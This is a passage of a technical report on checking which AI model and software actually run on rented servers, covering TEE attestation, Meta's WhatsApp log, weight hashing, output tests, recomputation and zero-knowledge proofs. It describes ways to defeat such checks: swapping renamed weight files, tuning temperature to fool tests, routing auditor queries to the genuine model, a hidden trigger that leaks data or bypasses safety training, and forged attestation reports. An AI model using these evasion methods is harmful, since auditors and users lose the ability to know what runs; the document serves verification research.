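The log was easier to bypass when Trail of Bits examined it. Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, including test logs that nobody monitored, and phones didn't check which log a signature came from. An engineer could have registered a malicious image in a test log, and users' phones would have accepted it. Phones also accepted old versions indefinitely, even after researchers had found flaws in them. Meta has fixed both problems. Entries for the basic VM image now expire after some weeks and entries for models after some months, and Meta publishes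 a list of withdrawn versions every three hours.

Users still have to trust Cloudflare. Many transparency logs use a *Merkle tree*, a structure of linked hashes that lets anyone check whether earlier entries have been changed or removed. Meta acknowledges in its white paper that its log doesn't use one. If Cloudflare signed a version and left it out of the log it shows to researchers, phones would still accept that version. Hess and colleagues list this reliance on a single party's honesty as unresolved, but classify the finding as only informational.

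Researchers also need the software itself, because the log contains only hashes. Meta promises to release the binaries to eligible researchers, but it may delay a version, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains a security fix other companies haven't yet announced. The basic VM image gets a new version every week and expires within weeks, so a delayed version could be out of use before any outsider has seen it. Trail of Bits recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay and pay an independent reviewer to examine delayed versions in the meantime.

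In the running example, a log would help the auditor with server 101, which reported the unexpected measurement 08be…d2. If the tenant had registered that value last Tuesday as an update to the chat service, the auditor would know which software to ask for. If the value wasn't in the log, the tenant would have a harder time explaining it.

### Hashing the weights

The launch measurement often doesn't depend on the model. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the image contains a general-purpose program that decrypts and runs whatever model it receives, so a company can change models without rebuilding the image. But two servers with the same measurement may run different models, so the checker needs a separate hash of the weights.

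There are two common ways to connect this hash to the attestation report. The image can include the expected hash and load only weights that match it, so the launch measurement covers the choice of model. Or the program can hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the report, either in the free field or, on Intel processors, in one of the measurements that software can extend. The second method is more flexible, but it works only if the measured program reports the correct hash, so someone must have reviewed that program.

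WhatsApp uses a version of the second method. Models and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each request) have their own entries in Cloudflare's log. The VM checks each file against its entry and includes the proof in the evidence it sends to the phone. Users can confirm that the model they are using has an entry in the log, but they can't examine the weights or prompts, which remain private.

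A model usually consists of many files, and the method of combining their hashes matters. Hess and colleagues found that Meta hashed the contents of each file, sorted the hashes alphabetically by file name, and hashed the resulting list. The list did not include the names, so someone could rename the files without changing the final hash, as long as the new names kept the files in the same order.

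A tenant could hide a second model if the folder's hash covers the contents of the files, in alphabetical order by filename, but not the filenames themselves. Suppose the serving software loads a file called `model` and ignores all others. The tenant prepares a folder with the approved weights in `model` and a different set of weights in `spare`. After the auditor has approved the folder's hash, the tenant renames `model` to `backup` and `spare` to `model`. The two sets of weights are still hashed in the same order, so the hash is the same, but the software now loads the unapproved weights.

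The simplest remedy, which Trail of Bits recommended to Meta, is to pack all files into one archive, names included, and hash the archive. The report's summary lists the issue as resolved, but the detailed finding lists it as unresolved and quotes Meta as still considering longer-term measures. Meta also argued that its model files can't contain code that the VM would run. This addresses the auditors' main worry, that a renamed file could take over the VM, but it wouldn't reassure someone who wants to know which model is running.

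The order of the weights in a file matters too. Gloria Z warns that a developer who wants to hide a model's structure may choose a hashing method that doesn't fully fix the order of its weights. For instance, if the developer sorted the weights by size before hashing them, every rearrangement of the same weights would have the same hash. Almost all of these rearrangements would be useless as models, but some might behave quite differently from the original.

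*Quantisation* complicates the comparison further because it gives a model a completely different hash, even if users would barely notice a difference in the answers. It stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and often makes the model faster, usually with a small loss of quality. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits.

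Software can hash the weights before or after it quantises them. Hashing them before makes the check easy, because the auditor can compare the result with the hash of the developer's original file. But the GPU then calculates with numbers that the hash doesn't cover, so the auditor has to make sure the measurement includes the conversion program and its settings. Otherwise the tenant could load the approved file, pass the check and replace the weights during the conversion. Hashing them afterwards covers the numbers the GPU uses, but the auditor has to repeat the conversion exactly to know which hash to expect.

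In the running example, the auditor can download the open-weight model and hash it. If the tenant uses the published file, the hashes should match. If the tenant has made its own 4-bit version, the hashes won't match, and the auditor should ask for the conversion program and run it on the public weights before drawing any conclusion.

Weight files can also contain executable code. At the time of the review, Meta loaded models from Python's *pickle* format, which can run arbitrary code when a program opens the file. Reviewers find such code harder to spot in a model file than in source code, because an attacker can disguise it and have it run only under certain conditions. Meta has switched to a format that holds only weights. An auditor should insist on such a format, because otherwise the hash of a model file may also cover code that nobody has reviewed.

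### How the published designs compare

Gloria Z lists Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil among the companies that already run private AI services of this kind. In all of them, the user's device checks the attestation report and then opens an encrypted connection to the TEE. Microsoft has a similar service on Azure. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), the service runs in Intel TDX virtual machines and publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt. This policy tells customers which versions to expect, but they should still ask how Microsoft builds those versions and who else can see the list.

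The table compares WhatsApp's service with two designs that have not been built. Bicakci's design is for a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant proposals.

| | WhatsApp Private Processing | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Bicakci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In use | Reference design | Proposal |
| Settings and later files | Launch measurement covers the system; containers, prompts and models need a log entry | Measurement covers the general-purpose program | Measurement covers software, prompt, scoring criteria and security settings |
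| Source to binary | Automated builds; outsiders can't reproduce the images | Reproducible build, binary analysis or a trusted third party | No method given |
| Public log | Yes, run by Cloudflare, without a Merkle tree | None proposed | Yes, for approved hashes; Merkle tree recommended for evaluation records |
| Weights | Hash in the log; weights private | Encrypted, with the key released after attestation; no separate hash proposed | Part of the measurement, directly or through a reference to encrypted weights |

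The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design has no public log or weights hash because it is meant to prevent theft, and a model owner who encrypts the weights already knows which model it supplied. An auditor who wants to know what a tenant runs would have to add both the log and the hash. WhatsApp has the most complete chain of the three, but its users must rely on Meta and its contracted reviewers to know where the binaries came from and what the model contains.

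### Running a safety test inside a TEE

Developers often publish test results to show that a model is safe, for example that it refuses 98% of requests for help with weapons. To confirm such a result, an outsider normally needs access to the model, which the developer may not want to give. The outsider may also want to keep the test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train the model to do well on just those questions.

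Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a TEE. Neither the developer nor the auditor has to show its material to the other, and outsiders can verify the result. A test of this kind could work as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor both review the test program and agree on its measurement.
2. The program starts in a confidential VM and sends each of them an attestation report.
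3. Both check the report. The developer then releases the key to the weights, and the auditor the key to the test questions.
4. The program hashes the weights and the questions, runs the test and calculates the score.
5. It puts a hash of all these results in a new attestation report, which the developer can publish with the score.

Anyone can verify that the model with a particular weights hash received a particular score on a given set of questions. When a user later connects to the developer's service and its report contains the same hash, the user knows the service runs the tested model.

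The match has to be exact. If the developer tests a model with 16-bit weights and offers a 4-bit version to the public, the hashes differ. The mismatch is inconvenient but correct, because the smaller version may behave differently and nobody has tested it. The report should also cover the system prompt and any safety filters, which should be the same in the test and in the service.

A developer could still run the test 20 times with slightly different prompts and publish only the best score. Each report would be genuine. To prevent this, the auditor could release the questions only once for each model, or require the program to record every run in a public log.

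Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their approach still depends on hardware makers. Gloria Z adds that researchers have so far demonstrated such protocols with small models in processor TEEs, and still need to test them with the largest models and on production systems. Speed tests by Asad and Grunseid suggest that confidential mode isn't the main obstacle, at least for models that fit on one server.

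Bicakci applies the idea to individual decisions. Suppose a research agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals. It keeps the model and scoring criteria secret so that applicants can't write their proposals to please the model. A rejected applicant may suspect that the agency used different criteria for their proposal or changed the score afterwards. In Bicakci's design, the agency would publish hashes of the approved model and criteria in advance, and the TEE would sign a record for each proposal containing:

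- a hash of the applicant's original file
- a hash of the cleaned-up text that went to the model
- the measurement, which covers the model and the criteria
- the model's scores and comments, and a time stamp

An appeals board could use the record to check that the agency assessed the right file with the approved model and left the scores unchanged. The cleaning step is meant to remove hidden instructions to the model, such as white text on a white background. It takes place outside the TEE, so a dishonest agency could also use it to remove a strong paragraph. The board would notice only if it repeated the cleaning and compared the hashes. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to do so. The design is only a proposal, and Bicakci hasn't measured how it performs.

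Even a perfect record wouldn't show that the agency's decision was fair, because, as Bicakci stresses, the approved model may be biased or the criteria badly designed.

### Unpredictable models and secret code

Even a checker who knows which weights are running can test the model on only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Hess and colleagues describe how Meta's engineers could exploit this by training a model to give unusually long answers, padded with invisible characters, whenever a message contained certain words. Encryption hides the content of an answer but not its length, so the engineers could tell from network traffic when someone had used one of these words. Checking the model's hash and log entry would not reveal the scheme, because both would be valid.

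Meta left this issue unresolved, arguing that the attack would be sophisticated and would reveal very little about users it couldn't identify. That seems reasonable for message summaries, but the same kind of hidden trigger could make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training. Hashing the model wouldn't reveal the trigger, and an ordinary safety test would probably miss it unless the testers happened to use the words that activate it.

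Even harmless software may do things that users don't expect. If a WhatsApp user's question needs recent information, the model can write a search query of up to 100 characters and send it out of the TEE, unencrypted, to Meta's servers. Meta discloses this, shows users each query and lets them turn the feature off. But a user who has only checked that the software is genuine and runs in a TEE might assume that no readable data leaves the TEE.

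Finding out about such behaviour requires reading the code, and if the code is secret, the owner decides who can read it. Anyone else can check whether two servers run the same program, or whether a server has changed programs since last week, but not what the program is for. WhatsApp shows its weights and prompts only to reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, so everyone else has to trust the reviewers about what the hashes represent.

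Gloria Z is unsure how much of an AI system can stay secret before an audit becomes meaningless. Secret weights may be less of a problem, because the serving software uses them as numbers in calculations, and a reviewer can check how the software handles them without knowing their values. But the serving software of large AI companies is complex and often secret too, and reviewers who see only part of it may misjudge the rest.

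In the running example, a tenant with secret serving software could let an independent reviewer read the source code, build the image and confirm that it produces a41f…7c. The auditor would then rely on the reviewer's statement and need a new one for every update. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect a well-designed general-purpose program to need few changes, which would mean fewer reviews. WhatsApp, however, updates its basic VM image every week. If each version received the 12 engineer-weeks that Trail of Bits spent on its review, the work would occupy 12 engineers full time, so reviewers would probably examine only what had changed since the last version.

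## Checks that do not rely on trusted hardware

An auditor may have no attestation report, for example because the tenant's chips can't produce one, or it may have a report but distrust the chip maker behind the signature. In either case, it can look for evidence in the model's answers or in the calculation that produced them.

| | Output tests | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
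| What the checker needs | Many answers from the service and from the genuine model | The weights, prompts, answers and settings | The prompt, the answer, a proof and a commitment to the weights |
| What a pass shows | The service's answers resemble the genuine model's | The recorded answers fit the declared model | The committed model gives this answer to this prompt |
| Cost | Often under a dollar per test | Little, if the checker reruns only a sample | Tens of times the original computing for each answer proved |
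| Main weakness | Misses small changes, and the service may treat test questions differently | The checker sees the weights and users' prompts | The service has to run a special version of the model |

### Testing a service's answers

An output test asks the service the same questions many times and compares its answers with those of the genuine model. The questions are repeated because a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it calculates, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A different model, or a cheaper version of the same one, will give some answers more often and others less often.

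The number of answers determines how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose that, when asked to name a colour, the genuine model returns "blue" 50% of the time and a cheaper substitute returns it 60% of the time. The checker counts how often the service returns "blue" and raises an alarm if the count is too far from half the answers. The limits in the table would produce a false alarm in about 5% of tests of a service that runs the genuine model.

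| Answers collected | Alarm if "blue" appears | Chance of catching the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 times or fewer, or 15 or more | 13% |
| 100 | 40 times or fewer, or 60 or more | 54% |
| 400 | 180 times or fewer, or 220 or more | 98% |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of answers the checker needs. If the substitute said "blue" 55% of the time, the checker would need 1,600 answers for the same 98% chance.

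Practical tests compare whole texts to get more information from each answer. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected ten answers to each of 25 prompts and counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. If the service's answers resemble each other more than they resemble the genuine model's, the two sources probably differ. In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been quantised or modified to add a hidden watermark to their text. It rarely detected a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

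In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services, from nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven (35%) gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. A service may fail because the company quantised the model to save money or made a mistake in its settings, so a failed test doesn't prove fraud, but only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose services all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that none of the companies knew about the tests before publication.

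Checkers can also test models whose weights are secret, as long as they can get answers from the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested three "shadow APIs" this way. These are unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. In one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers detectably different from those of the official models on two sets of questions. A separate method, which identifies a model from characteristic features of its answers, gave broadly consistent results. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a pass as a certificate, because the test covers only the questions asked.

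A dishonest service can also adjust its answers to pass a test. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) examined a simple test that measures the average probability the genuine model assigns to the service's answers. They quantised a model, then tuned its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choices are, until the average returned to its expected value. The test then did hardly better than chance. They also cite a newer test that needs about 100 reference answers per prompt and still can't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from unquantised ones.

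A tenant that recognises the checker's account or questions can route those questions to the genuine model, so the checker should use ordinary accounts and ask questions that real users might ask. Even a perfect test would cover only the servers that answer users. In the running example, if 28 of the 128 servers secretly train a model, the test would miss them because they produce no answers.

### Rerunning a random sample

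With the model's weights, a checker can repeat individual requests and see whether it gets the same answers. In the running example, this could work as follows:

1. The tenant records the prompt, answer and settings of every request, and gives the auditor a hash of all the records.
2. The auditor picks some of the records at random.
3. The tenant hands over these records, and the auditor uses the hash to check that nobody has changed them.
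4. The auditor runs the prompts through the declared model on its own machines and compares the results.

The tenant must supply the hash before it learns which records the auditor will pick. Otherwise it could prepare correct answers for just those records.

A small sample can reveal widespread cheating. If 1% of a tenant's records are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, because the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. This is true whether the tenant has a million records or a billion. If only 0.1% are false, the auditor needs to check about 3,000 records for the same chance. A sample of 300 will almost certainly miss a single false record among a million.

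The cost is low for ordinary chat. If each of the 300 answers has 1,000 tokens, the auditor has to process 300,000 tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. Checking is also faster than generating, because the auditor already has the finished text and can process all of it at once, while the service had to produce it one token at a time.

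*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that applied this method to text generated on outsiders' machines. Its checks ran up to 100 times faster than the original generation. The project paid for valid batches of text and penalised invalid ones. The machines' owners didn't know which batches it would check, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

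Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

GPUs add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are processing at the same time, and the order slightly changes the result. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, which then affects every later token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent the same prompt to the same model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers.

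One way to make different chips produce identical results is to fix the order of the calculations. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes a software library that does this, part of a system called Verde. An auditor can then look for exact matches, but only if the tenant has used the same software from the start. Most companies choose their software for speed, so auditors usually have to accept small differences and decide how large a difference is suspicious.

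TOPLOC compares *activations*, the thousands of intermediate values that a model's last layer produces for each token. Once every 32 tokens, the service saves the 128 largest values, which rounding affects least, and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The checker recalculates the activations and accepts small deviations from the fingerprint. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, report no false alarms and no missed changes in tests with different models, altered instructions and different number formats.

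That record covers a limited number of trials. Ong and colleagues ran 400 prompts on three models to test whether a change of GPU would cause false alarms. Even if that counts as 1,200 separate trials, by the sampling arithmetic above, a false alarm rate of 0.25% would still have had about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. At that rate, a million honest answers would lead to 2,500 false accusations. The method also struggles to distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculations and to detect slight retraining.

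A tenant can get a perfect score from TOPLOC with text that the declared model didn't write. The tenant has a small model write the answer, then runs the finished text through the declared model once to get the right activations. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, checks how the service chose each token. A computer calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, the *seed*. Many services add one of these numbers to the score of each candidate token and pick the token with the highest total. A checker that knows the seed can calculate the same totals and predict almost every choice. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched the predictions.

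For the remaining tokens, the checker measures how far the total for the service's choice fell below the highest total. Suppose the checker calculates 8.31 for "river" and 8.30 for "stream", and the service chose "stream". A rounding difference could easily explain this. But if the total for "stream" was only 5, the service probably used a different model or settings. The checker averages these shortfalls over many tokens.

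| Change to the service | Tokens needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | About 300 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | Typically 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, checked on a different type of GPU | Not reliably detected in one of three models |

These results are for models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues also developed a fingerprint of the activations that can reveal 4-bit weights from just two tokens, but it has the same gap as TOPLOC. They allowed false alarms in 1% of honest batches, so an auditor who checks 300 honest batches should expect about three false alarms, and should retest any flagged batch with more text before accusing anyone.

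The tenant shouldn't choose the seeds, because it could try many until one produced the answer it wanted. If users or the auditor choose them, the service has to accept a seed with each request. Without a shared seed, the auditor can still set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. But a dishonest tenant could run the genuine model only for requests with that setting.

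### Who can be trusted with the weights and prompts

Recomputation suits the running example because anyone can download the model. If the model were secret, its owner would have to give the auditor the weights. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that an ordinary customer of a commercial chat service never gets the weights, the service's hidden instructions or the seeds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the two sides could build a small computing cluster that both can guard and do the reruns there.

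Even when the model is public, the tenant in the running example would have to give the auditor some of the user conversations that it uses encryption to protect. The tenant could ask users for permission, but users who consent aren't a random sample, and the tenant would know whose requests the auditor might check.

Allen and colleagues describe systems for settling disputes between two parties who both have the weights but get different results. The parties compare their intermediate results to narrow the disagreement down to a single operation, and a referee checks only that operation instead of repeating the entire calculation. A system called TAO accepts a result if it lies within a rounding tolerance set in advance for that type of operation. These systems catch a false result only if someone honest notices it and challenges it.

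### Proving an answer with mathematics

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that a model with particular weights produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. The model owner first publishes a *commitment*, a short value calculated from the weights that commits the owner to them without revealing them. The service then produces a proof for each answer, and anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check it.

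To make the proof, the service turns each step of the model's calculation into equations between whole numbers. It encodes all the values as a polynomial, an expression such as 3x<sup>2</sup> + 5x + 1, so that one wrong value gives a different polynomial. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 1,000 have the same value at no more than 1,000 points. A checker that picks a point at random from two billion therefore has at most a one in two million chance of missing the error. Real systems choose from far more points, which makes the chance of accepting a false proof negligible. The checker needs only a few values from the polynomial, so it doesn't have to repeat the calculation.

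These proofs have recently become much faster. In 2025, Ong et al. and Karvonen et al. each used figures from an earlier system, zkLLM, to estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take weeks, assuming a separate proof for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a whole sequence at once. One GPU took 92.5 seconds to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens for a model with 32 billion weights, at a cost of 6.4 cents.

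Anthropic's system FlashProve has produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model with such proofs so far. The model has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The figures for FlashProve in the table come from Solberg and Song, who have both built competing systems.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion weights | About 400 billion weights |
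| Proving time on one GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
| Compared with ordinary computing | 41 to 50 times as long | 71 to 93 times as long |
| Size of a proof | 135 megabytes | 19 megabytes |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |
| What one proof covers | The whole answer | One token, by default |

The two comparisons with ordinary computing use different baselines. Solberg compares proving time with the time Sable's own software takes to run the model. Song compares it with the time vLLM, a fast open-source program for running models, takes to read a prompt, which is quicker than writing an answer.

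Proving every answer would be unaffordable for a large service. If Sable's ratio held for the running example, the tenant would need between 42,000 and 51,000 additional GPUs to prove all the answers its 1,024 GPUs produce. But an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample, as with recomputation. At Sable's speed and price, 300 proofs of 4,096 tokens each would take one GPU less than eight hours and cost about 19 dollars.

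A Sable proof reveals some information about the calculation. If the weights were secret, about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak them, so Solberg recommends the system only for open-weight models.

Both systems also require the service to run a whole-number version of the model, because the proof needs exact equations. In Sable's tests, this version and the original model preferred the same next token at only 86.3% of positions. The difference matters less than this figure suggests, because two wordings can be equally good. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard knowledge and maths tests. But a tenant that serves the original version may be unable to prove its honest answers, so it has to switch before the auditor asks for proofs.

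Song proves randomly chosen parts of the ordinary calculation and allows for rounding. With the default settings, a service could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Stricter settings need more samples and take longer. The largest model in Song's main test has only 0.6 billion weights, and its proof took 450 seconds.

Even a perfect proof doesn't show which model the service uses if the weights are secret, because the commitment shows only that the model is the same every time. The proof also doesn't show where the calculation took place, so the tenant could produce its proofs on a few machines elsewhere and use the 1,024 rented GPUs for something else.

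### Proofs about training

In *proof-of-learning*, a developer saves intermediate versions of a model during training, along with the data used between them, and a checker reruns randomly chosen stretches to see whether one version leads to the next. *Proof-of-training-data* uses similar records to support claims about which data went into a model. The main weakness of both is that a developer may be able to invent a training history that passes the checks. For example, it could choose data and code that make a rerun stretch end at the right weights, even though the model was trained another way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem. Rounding differences accumulate from step to step, which makes it harder to tell an honest record from a forged one. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the rerun, but they are still far too slow to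 cover a whole training run. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving the calculations for 512 tokens took 131 seconds with a model of 13 billion weights. At that speed, a training run on a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years to prove, so a checker would again have to rely on samples.

### What an operator can do with only ciphertext

An operator that sees only ciphertext needs the tenant or the model owner to cooperate in any of these checks. It can't read the answers to test them, it doesn't have the prompts or weights to rerun the model, and only someone with the weights and the details of the calculation can produce a proof. If the chat service is open to the public, the operator can sign up and test the answers, but it then depends on the access that the tenant gives its users.

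Tenants with a lot to hide are the least likely to cooperate. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of overseeing models in use, including verification methods. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a company or agency that runs the model, has the resources of a state, and wants to deceive the checker.

The operator can use the contract to ask an ordinary commercial tenant for cooperation. The tenant in the running example could give the operator a hash of its records every day. The operator would learn nothing about the conversations from the hash, but the tenant could no longer change the records unnoticed.

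An auditor could have 300 conversations with the service through ordinary accounts and later ask for the records of only those conversations, without exposing any real user's prompts. The auditor could recompute the answers with the published weights, and would notice if any of the conversations were missing. If the tenant had left a random 1% of conversations out of its records, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap.

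## How attestation evidence has been forged

A forged attestation report can mislead an auditor about a server even if the auditor checks every field correctly. Since September 2025, several groups of researchers have shown how to forge reports on Intel and AMD server processors. Some attached cheap devices to a server's memory, while others needed only the server's own firmware and hypervisor.

DDR4 and DDR5 are types of server memory, and DDR5 is the newer one. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. The costs in the table are for equipment only.

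| Attack | Access needed | Cost | What it forged or read | Products affected | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Physical | About $1,000 | Intel signing key, forged SGX reports | Intel SGX with DDR4 | No |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, brief | Under $50 | SGX memory, falsified AMD reports | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | No |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel signing key, forged TDX and SGX reports, keys inside an AMD confidential VM | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | No |
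| TDX live-migration flaw (February 2026) | Hypervisor | None | Could give the hypervisor extra privileges | Some versions of Intel's TDX module | Yes |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Hypervisor and firmware | None | Forged reports, VM memory | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Physical, brief, plus hypervisor and firmware | $159 | Forged TDX reports, VM memory | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP (more limited), with DDR5 | No |
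| Mior (November 2026) | Hypervisor and firmware | None | Forged reports, VM memory | AMD SEV-SNP | In part |

### Encryption that repeats itself

Current Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory deterministically, which means that under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program stores a thousand yes-or-no answers at one address, one after another, someone watching the wires to the memory chips sees only two different ciphertexts. Once they find out what one of them means, they know all thousand answers.

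Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University exploited this weakness in an attack called WireTap. They put an *interposer*, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, into a server with DDR4 memory, and matched the ciphertexts they recorded with the data they encrypted. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, puts the cost at about 1,000 dollars. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of a blockchain company that uses TEEs, reports that the researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. With this key they forged SGX reports that Intel's verification software accepted.

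In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the attack to DDR5 memory and to TDX. They built their set-up from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. All TDX and SGX reports depend on one Intel program that certifies the keys used to sign them. Chuang and colleagues reconstructed this program's key from its memory traffic, on a server that had every current security update and counted as fully trusted. The key let them sign any TDX report they liked on any computer, even one without a TEE.

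A forged processor report also undermines the evidence from the GPUs. Approved software in the VM normally links the GPUs' reports to the processor's report, but someone who forges the processor's report can link it to any GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own. They then ran a language model's chat interface without any TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

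On AMD's newest processors, researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM. An AMD feature hides the VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone with a device attached to the memory wires. Stealing these keys is serious for the tenant, but it doesn't by itself produce a forged AMD attestation report.

### Old data that passes for new

Server processors also don't check whether encrypted memory is *fresh*, meaning it holds the latest data written to it. Suppose a program replaces "access granted" with "access denied". If the new entry never reaches the memory chip, the processor later reads the old one and decrypts it correctly, and the program lets the user in. AMD and Intel prevent the hypervisor from restoring old pages through software, but their access rules don't control the signals on the wires between the processor and the memory chips.

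In Battering RAM, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer that makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The processor checks for such duplicates while the server starts, so the interposer behaves normally then and starts creating them only afterward. Keysight reports that the researchers could read and change memory protected by SGX and falsify attestation on AMD processors.

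DDR5 blocks this trick because it sends commands to memory in a new format. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to exploit the missing freshness check. An interposer makes a memory module ignore selected writes without the processor detecting it. Someone has to visit the server once to install the interposer, which takes minutes. After that, the attacker works entirely through software.

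The researchers used DDRop to disrupt the TDX module when it set up a new address table for a VM. The module tried to clear the table, but the interposer dropped those writes, so the table kept entries that the attacker had prepared. The attacker's own VM could then reach any location in the server's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways:

- They switched another VM into debug mode, copied its memory in plain form and restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success.
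- They overwrote the launch measurement of their own VM with the measurement of a legitimate program. The TDX module then issued a valid report with the false measurement.

In DDRop, Intel's own hardware and software produce the forged report, so the forgery doesn't require a stolen key and revoking keys wouldn't stop the attack.

Manufacturers gave up stronger memory encryption to make TEEs work with large memories. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier consumer version of SGX avoided deterministic encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version supports a terabyte. Intel has told them it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for new hardware that solves the problem as unrealistic as of 2026.

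### Firmware in the operator's hands

A server runs *firmware*, also called BIOS or UEFI, before it starts the hypervisor. The operator can replace much of this firmware, so AMD tells tenants not to trust it. But the firmware still configures the routes data takes between parts of the processor.

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used malicious firmware to set these routes wrongly. AMD's security processor, which signs attestation reports, also sets up the table that records which VM owns each page of memory. They diverted the processor's writes, so the table was never properly set up, but the server still treated the table's protection as active. The hypervisor could then read and change a VM's memory. It could also forge attestation reports, or turn on debug mode after the tenant had checked a genuine report.

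Fabricked and DDRop both work by causing an important write to be dropped, but Fabricked requires no device or physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack succeeded every time. The researchers confirmed it on AMD's Zen 5 processors, and AMD has also issued updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4. They informed AMD in August 2025, eight months before it published its advisory.

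Fixing Fabricked didn't remove the underlying weakness. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) tricked the security processor into writing attacker-chosen values. In *Mior* (2026), the attacker redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The processor's start-up checks succeed while important memory protections remain off, so the attacker can again forge valid reports.

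AMD's fixes for Mior are arriving in stages. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported in mid-November that AMD had firmware dated 12 August for the security features, but would not give server makers the accompanying platform firmware until December. The article also covers Skyfall, which lets a malicious host read data from confidential VMs but not forge attestation reports.

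An attacker can also take over a VM after it has produced a genuine attestation report. StackWarp, which researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center disclosed in January 2026, lets a malicious host run its own code inside an AMD confidential VM. It can also reveal a private key from a single faulty signature, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). A host that steals the key that secures a network connection could use it to relay another machine's genuine report. AMD had already released updates for most affected processors in July and October 2025.

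All the published forgeries that need only software target AMD, but this is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to examine Intel but gave up because Intel doesn't document how it checks its internal routes.

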